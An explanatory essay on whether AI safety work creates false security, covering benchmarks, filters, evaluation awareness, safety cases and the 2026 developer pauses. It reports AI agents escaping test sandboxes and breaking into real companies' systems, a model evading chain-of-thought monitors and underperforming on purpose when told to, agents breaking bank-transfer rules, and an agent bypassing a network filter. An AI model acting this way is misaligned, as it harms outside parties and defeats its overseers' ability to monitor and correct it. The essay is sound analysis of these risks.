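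Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. A safeguard that removes the danger costs $200 million. It would save society $1 billion on average but the developer only $100 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Trout argues that insurance can sometimes correct this. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and charged $1 billion less to developers with the safeguard, the developer would buy it. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would have even less reason to buy it than without insurance.

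Whether safety work increases overall risk also depends on how far people can expand the dangerous activity. In the levee example, property had to grow more than fourfold before average losses exceeded their old level. A town can grow that much in a few decades, but few commuters could drive four times as far, however safe their cars became. An AI developer can run thousands of extra copies of a model within weeks and connect them to new tools, even at its performance boundary.

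## Tests of whether AI systems look safer than they are

A developer that can expand this fast has to use tests to judge how dangerous its model is. In the formula for overall risk, a test that makes the model look safer than it is raises *b*, the reduction in risk that people believe in, above *a*, the actual reduction. Researchers have measured this gap in several ways. A measured gap shows that a false belief would be easy to form, but not that any developer, official or customer formed one and acted on it.

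### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can report progress on safety without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues measured how often safety benchmark scores rise with capability.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treat anything below 40% as low.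 For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68% with one another.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | 33% |
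| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written by people | −31% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Scores on around half of all the benchmarks mostly followed capability.

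The result can depend on which formula is used to measure whether a model's confidence is justified. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another claims 99% and is right 90% of the time. The second model is overconfident, but it scores 0.10 against the first model's 0.24 because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy. A measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy gave the 20% correlation in the table.

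A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever caused the improvement. But this doesn't show that overall risk has fallen, because the same gain in capability also gives the model more knowledge about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-5 can produce dangerous material that GPT-2 can't. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

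Later studies of agents, models that act through software tools, had conflicting results. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer over long tasks, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, though it counted only runs with a clear verdict. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the opposite in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −44%. When they extended the comparison to 40 models, it was −16%, which could easily be chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that a safety score does or doesn't rise with capability, and Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks measure and report the correlation.

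### Narrow tests, broad conclusions

An accurate test can still mislead someone who treats its result as a measure of the whole system's safety. Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that one safety score could not substitute for another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but came second to last on one that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. On a third, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A developer that quoted only the first result could call this model the safest of the 18.

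Even the first result may overstate how safe the models are, because that benchmark gives a model credit for failing at a harmful task. A model that lacks the ability to do the task can score as well as one that refuses. The benchmark with the records has a different weakness. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get 0.69 on its main score, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

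Small tests also give very uncertain results. The harmful-task benchmark contains 44 basic tasks. If a model refused all 44, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real use also differs from the tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counted 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour, 34 of which take place in a sandbox, a simulated environment where mistakes do no damage.

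Tests can also miss whole groups of users. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind, then release them to children and to old people with failing memories. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a suggestion an adult would probably have ignored. Williams and Scurrell haven't tried out the tests they propose, so nobody knows how many of these incidents the tests would have prevented.

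A developer's own report is sometimes more careful than a summary of it. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google states that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical capability levels in its safety framework, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deception. But Google adds that the model showed some ability in all four areas and was significantly better than earlier models at helping with cyberattacks, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Readers who remember only the first statement will think the model safer than Google's testers did, and may also assume that it passed tests for dangers outside those four areas, much as readers trusted headlines that carried no warning.

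### Harm that a filter blocks

Many companies put filters around a model to stop dangerous actions. If the filters work, no harm appears on record even when the model keeps attempting those actions.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether two models would follow a simulated bank's ban on transfers of more than $1,000 when ordinary requests conflicted with it. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rule. With a tool for transferring money, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the request. The other model, Mistral 7B, also broke the rule much more often with the tool under most framings.

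The researchers ran the bank with and without a filter that blocked prohibited transfers. When the request required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases with the filter and completed one in 41% of cases without it. Yu and colleagues take the difference as violations that the filter suppressed. But the 41% comes from the run without the filter, so the filter can't explain why that figure is lower.

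A clearer comparison uses only the runs with the filter on. The model attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of them but completed none, because the simulated filter blocked every attempt. The model would therefore have looked obedient to anyone who checked only the account balances.

A filter protects a bank that keeps it in place, but a clean record with the filter can mislead the bank about how safe the model is without it. Suppose a filter misses one prohibited transfer in a thousand, and two models each handle 10,000 requests for prohibited transfers a month. One model attempts the transfer in 82% of cases and the other in 1%. With the filter, the first completes about eight prohibited transfers a month and the second about one every ten months, and a busy bank might not notice either. If the bank then connects both models to a new system that the filter doesn't cover, the first makes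 8,200 prohibited transfers a month and the second 100. The bank could have seen this difference earlier by counting attempted transfers as well as completed ones.

The study covers a single task and two models much less capable than the best of 2026. Yu and colleagues also designed many of the requests to put the models under pressure, so failures would probably be less common in everyday use. They suggest that this difference could make people overconfident, since users who rarely create such pressure will rarely see a failure.

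### Models that recognise a test

Counting attempts doesn't help if a model makes none because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people they asked and 50% for guessing.

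Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, the model remarked, without being asked, that it might be in a test. This figure is a poor guide to how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without saying so and because the figure depends on how realistic the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

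Recognising a test skews the results only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 13% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 4.4%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 80%, they will measure 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

A developer that finds a fault in testing may try to train it away, but Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training can hide a fault instead of removing it. They put the fault there on purpose, so their experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens.

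### What certificates and safety cases prove

A completely accurate certificate can still give a false impression. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a developer prove that a particular guardrail ran before an agent replied. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's answers or actions. It runs in a sealed part of a computer, which signs a record of the exact code it ran. Users can check the signature without seeing the developer's private software. The check detected every alteration the researchers made to the guardrail, the record or the reply.

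The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. One guardrail in the experiments caught only 54% of unsafe items. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code and build an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

If the guardrail cuts risk by 54% but users misread the certificate as showing a 95% cut, the threshold for *r* in the earlier formula falls from 1 to about 0.26.

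A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. They argued that a model would need two things to do so: the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled people, and a basic understanding of its own situation. Their tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

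*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review, which took about four person-months, of DeepMind's argument that its model lacks the abilities needed for scheming. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters for deployment, that the model lacks these abilities in real use. They found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed, and no clear statement of whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory.

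They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. These incidents show that a single change can cause enormous damage before anyone stops it. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a system with harmful aims could succeed without hiding those aims.

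Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. If it was only research, its gaps may not have misled anyone. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, which made their criticism possible, and said the argument was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

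In a harsher criticism, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In nuclear power, for instance, society first decides how much risk to accept, and engineers then have to show that a plant stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies choose their own limits and state them vaguely. For example, companies promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how likely it may be.

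They make the same complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Officials who know the older meanings may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

The standards behind the older terms can be very demanding. The strictest level in a scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, while the harmful-task benchmark has 44 tasks.

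Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, and they don't identify an official who approved an unsafe system because these words misled them. Their accusation also goes further than the external review does. Barrett and colleagues agree that the DeepMind case falls well short of normal safety engineering, but they attribute this to the immaturity of the whole field. If they are right, the companies may be trying to adopt the methods but doing it badly. An official who assumes that "safety case" means what it means for a nuclear plant could be misled either way.

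### Evidence that safeguards reduce harm

Imperfect safeguards can still prevent a great deal of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that 86% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unprotected version of Claude, but only 4.4% succeeded when filters screened its inputs and outputs. Anthropic was testing its own product, and determined attackers may do better than automated ones. But if the figures hold in real use, attempts would have to increase almost twentyfold for as many to succeed as without the filters.

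*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies could differ in safety even with similar capability scores. This suggests that companies' choices affect safety, though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

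Other safeguards do much less. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, adding safety instructions to an agent's prompt typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%. An increase in exposure of about 11% would cancel even a 10% cut. If a company calls both kinds of safeguard "protections", its customers can't tell which kind they are getting.

The tests still have some value. After allowing for differences in capability, Wang and colleagues found a 72% correlation between models' scores on the harmful-task benchmark and their resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test. Some agreement was likely because the two tests measure related behaviour, but the correlation would be hard to explain if the scores were meaningless.

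Most of the evidence for the gap comes from people who work on AI safety. Ren and several of his colleagues were at the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic reported its own model's remarks about tests, and Jin and colleagues presented their certificate and the warning about it in the same paper. This work brings *b* closer to *a*, so it reduces false security, and a critic who counts only the reassuring results of safety research overlooks it.

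The corrections have to reach the people who rely on the results, and those people's everyday experience with a system may outweigh them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people come to rely on an AI system after using it many times with satisfactory results, while severe failures may be too rare to make them cautious. They offer this as a perspective and have not measured it.

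One bias benchmark includes a set of easy questions only for comparison with the hard ones. Scores on the easy questions mostly follow capability, with a correlation of 77%, but Ren and colleagues found that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, still reported these scores as a measure of safety.

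## What AI developers did after their safety work

A misleading test score adds to overall risk only if someone acts on it. Unusually detailed accounts published in 2025 and 2026 explain why AI companies released certain models, how their safeguards failed and when they stopped work. Most come from the companies themselves, and none can show what a company would have done without the safety work.

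### Releases that depended on safeguards

Trammell suggested that RLHF may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. The history of early chatbots supports this only in part. Guest and colleagues point out that nobody thinks OpenAI ever meant to release GPT-4 before training it to be harmless. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after internet trolls got it to post abusive messages, so bad behaviour can keep a product off the market. But in 2023 Microsoft was willing to release Sydney, apparently without the RLHF that would have restrained it.

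In more recent cases, safeguards have been more closely connected to releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's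 *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then expand access to more people who defend computer systems. Accounts it considers risky get more refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI wants to reduce these interruptions over time. If it does so by loosening the safeguards after customers come to rely on the model, exposure will remain high with less protection in place.

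OpenAI released Astra, a more dangerous model, once it had better safeguards. This is risk compensation, which doesn't require a mistake. OpenAI said openly that Astra was much better at attacking computers than earlier models and therefore needed more protection. The release involves a false sense of security only if the safeguards reduce risk by less than OpenAI believes.

OpenAI's figures show how much depends on that judgement. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a request that gets through may do more harm with a more capable model. If it does three times as much, the expected harm per attempt still falls by 38%. Under the same assumption, if Astra refuses only 80% of requests from real attackers while Sol's rate stays at 59%,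 the expected harm per attempt rises by 46%. These refusal rates don't account for Astra's filters and access limits, so fewer attacks should succeed than the rates suggest.

OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra would attack computers without anyone asking it to. The company gave models a very hard task and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra during none.

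But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of that drop may be because the monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

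After releasing Astra, OpenAI kept revising its safety evidence and expanding Astra's use. In the change log of the system card, Astra's main safety report, OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Even if each agent is safe on its own, they add exposure that a count of chatbot users would not include.

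### Tests that weren't isolated

Companies also rely on safeguards when they test unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. To measure their full abilities, it ran them without many of the safeguards its products have, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

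According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But agents had been bypassing its restrictions since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage. A security team removed some of their access, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the earlier observations were.

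The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

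The people who let the tests continue evidently thought the tests were safer than they were. It is less clear whether this belief led OpenAI to run a riskier test. A developer has to test a model without some of its safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, so OpenAI might have run the same tests even if it had trusted the sandbox less.

Trust in the sandbox may better explain why OpenAI had so little backup. The company already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest.

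OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the monitors would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of this one to make them better at spotting that kind of behaviour.

According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, earlier tests had shown that models could escape, and someone had warned OpenAI that the way it trained them might lead to a hacking attack. If the report is right, part of OpenAI's problem was that the people who could have stopped the tests either didn't hear the warning or weren't persuaded by it.

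After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and encouraged other developers to do the same. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, although the tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment.

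Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before Anthropic discovered it. A small check would probably have missed the problem, because if each incident took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

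| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff believed | The sandbox kept the agents off the internet | The tests ran in isolated, fictional environments |
| What was true | Agents had been reaching the internet since May | A misconfigured environment gave models access to the internet |
| How the company found out | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | A review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure |
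| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and new rules for stopping a test | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and new tests for this kind of misbehaviour |

Anthropic had overrated its audits of models before release, as well as its isolation. It acknowledged that the audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe, so anyone who relied on them would have thought the models safer than they were. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so perfect isolation elsewhere would not have prevented the incident.

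All these tests were safety work, and they caused some harm even though no one released a model. They also exposed behaviour that could have done more harm in a product, so the harm alone doesn't show that the companies should have tested less. It is more useful for judging how much protection a test needs while its safeguards are off.

OpenAI's new rules reverse the choice that its staff made in June. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models as capable as Sol use tools. It estimates that this monitoring increases the computing power needed for that work by roughly 20%, which is more than it would need to use just to look careful.

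### What published commitments guarantee

People outside a company can't watch its tests, so they often have to judge it by its promises. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework obliges anyone to do. They used a method from the study of how people use objects. It distinguishes between what an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry.

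Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk that researchers had compiled from the academic literature. By their count, the framework requests at least some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. It lets OpenAI decide whether to evaluate the other 18, and it doesn't require evaluation in any of the 24. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

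They also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They base this on OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" categories because they had played no practical part in its decisions. This conclusion is debatable, since removing an unused category allows such a release but does little to encourage it.

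The finding that the framework "demands" nothing also results partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for requirements that nobody can get around, and they describe the framework as materially just a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet that standard. Still, anyone who assumed that the safety group could block a release would have had a false sense of security, even if OpenAI followed the document exactly.

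OpenAI did better in 2026 than the minimum its framework guarantees. The framework's Critical threshold contributed to the delay of Astra, although the chief executive had the power to overrule the safety group. But OpenAI wrote in August that rapid progress called for a broader approach than the current framework, so anyone who had treated the framework as a complete plan would have overrated it.

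Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This exception follows the same logic as theoretical models of competition between firms, in which a company that holds back alone falls behind.

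A promise to pause reassures people most before the company has to give anything up to keep it. If the company withdraws the promise when rivals get close, people who relied on it may have missed a chance to press for a law. But Anthropic dropped its pledge publicly, so attentive officials could correct their expectations. Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training a few months later.

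### When developers held back

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while its product teams stopped developing new features. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by then, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

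Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded with another, broader pause on training its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

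These decisions are the strongest evidence that safety work can make developers take less risk. After tests found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, the company gave up a release. The summer pauses came after real damage, and fit the hope that people will respond to a small failure before a larger one happens. But the pauses don't show how much of the response came from concern about safety. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and a company under investigation has other reasons to be careful.

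The pauses also meet Trammell's condition for risk compensation, which is that developers are holding back. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, evidence that the new safeguards worked could lead the company to restart it, and OpenAI did so on 28 August. The restart was a correct response to a lower risk if that evidence was accurate, but it came too early if the evidence was too favourable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and the developer won't start it unless the chance is below 2%. New safeguards cut the chance to 5%, but the developer believes they have cut it to 1%, so it starts the run. It would have kept the run on hold if it had known the true figure, or if it had never added the safeguards. But if rivals or investors would soon have forced it to start anyway, the safeguards halved the risk.

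The September incident shows that OpenAI's controls were still imperfect about three weeks after the restart. It doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, because OpenAI may have expected some failures and planned to catch them early. The company stopped the affected run, whereas in June its staff had let the evaluation continue.

### The dispute over company safety teams

People on the forums where the worry about false security developed have also argued over whether anyone should work on safety inside an AI company. An AI company depends on investors, customers, staff and regulators, all of whom could restrict it if they thought it was dangerous. Critics of company safety teams think the teams reassure these groups far more than they reduce the danger, which lets the company keep building larger systems.

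The argument also relies on the claim that nobody can make very general AI systems safe as fast as companies are building them. If this is true, the team can add little real safety, and even slight reassurance does more harm than good. But if the team can prevent serious harm, that benefit at least partly offsets the harm from reassurance. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether technical safety work succeeds, and only part of it is about how outsiders react to that work.

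Defenders reply that the argument implies AI companies should spend less on safety, which they find too surprising to accept without strong evidence. They also doubt that investors or regulators can tell a good safety team from a poor one. If outsiders can't, better work improves safety without doing much for the company's reputation. Some safety work, such as monitoring models for new abilities and reporting the findings, also makes a company look more dangerous. OpenAI's August warning about Astra is an example, though a critic could answer that warning people about a model's extraordinary power also advertises it.

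The two sides may be talking about different decisions. Setting up a safety team could greatly reassure outsiders, because they can easily see whether a company has one. Adding one more capable researcher to an existing team would hardly change that impression but could still prevent an accident. A person considering a job offer faces the second decision.

A related dispute concerns technical research wherever it takes place. One side argues that AI differs from cars because engineers can build AI systems without understanding them. On this view, research addresses the dangers people understand and leaves the others, so perceived risk falls much further than actual risk. Excessive caution about some dangers doesn't protect against the others. Officials may also see several companies pursue the same line of research and conclude that experts consider it sufficient, when the researchers may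 have chosen it because they expected nobody to adopt anything stronger.

Critics reply that this reasoning would also count against most past safety work. Engineers in other fields mostly didn't worry about risk compensation, and they still reduced deaths. The critics argue that companies would advance at nearly the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow, so the work can't be what allows them to advance. They also think stronger measures, such as a complete ban on the most advanced AI research, are very unlikely, so weaker measures can do little to reduce their chances. They conclude that the effect exists but is too small to change which research people should do.

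The critics answer that the most reckless companies are the wrong ones to consider. They expect humanity to survive only if governments and cautious developers gain enough influence to restrain the others. On this view, the harm depends on whether safety research makes those governments and cautious developers overconfident. Someone who thinks they have no chance of restraining the others can accept this argument and still see little harm in the research.

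The pauses of 2026 somewhat strengthen the critics' case. Before the summer, it was easy to argue that companies would go ahead whatever safety researchers did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some training wait for better safeguards, so the people who build and approve those safeguards now influence when it resumes. That influence also lets a good safety team keep a dangerous run on hold.

Many supporters of safety research hope it will lead people to use AI more. In May 2026, experts from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries hoped the results would inform policies that let everyone use AI "safely and with confidence". They said that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents were a barrier to adoption, and that research could remove this barrier.

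More confidence leads to more exposure, which is worthwhile if the systems are safe enough and the benefits are large. The same experts wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Their recommendation therefore doesn't assume that research alone will justify confidence.

### Remedies that developers have adopted

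In 2023, Guest and colleagues recommended outside audits, clear statements of a method's limits and the ability to correct a release. Companies have since adopted parts of each.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't assess the decisions in May and June that let the tests continue. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. An investigation after an accident can correct a false belief only once the harm has happened.

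Guest and colleagues wanted outsiders to assess high-risk systems because a developer has a strong incentive to find its own system safe. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude come closer to this, as do the external auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord. Neither arrangement gives the outsider power to stop a release. Guest and colleagues also suggested that governments could pay experts to assess companies' safety claims publicly, praising good work as well as criticising bad work to give companies a reason to do better.

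Companies have become more open about the limits of their methods. OpenAI published its finding that Astra was harder to monitor and said that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable. Anthropic warned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. Guest and colleagues asked for a clear indication of whether a technique will work on later systems, and these statements come close to that. They would be more useful if the companies also said at what level of capability a safeguard is likely to fail and what they will do then.

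Of the remedies, OpenAI has most fully adopted the ability to correct a model after releasing it. People use Astra through OpenAI's own services, so the company can change who has access and what the model will do. If a monitor flags an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, but a task running through another company's software stops. These corrections work only if OpenAI notices the problem in time, and the company took about a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

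Developers that publish a model's weights can't correct a release in this way, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it and remove its safeguards. The experts who met in Singapore estimated that such models were between 3 and 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability. If the gap stays that size, models with Astra's hacking skills could be available for anyone to download by September 2027.
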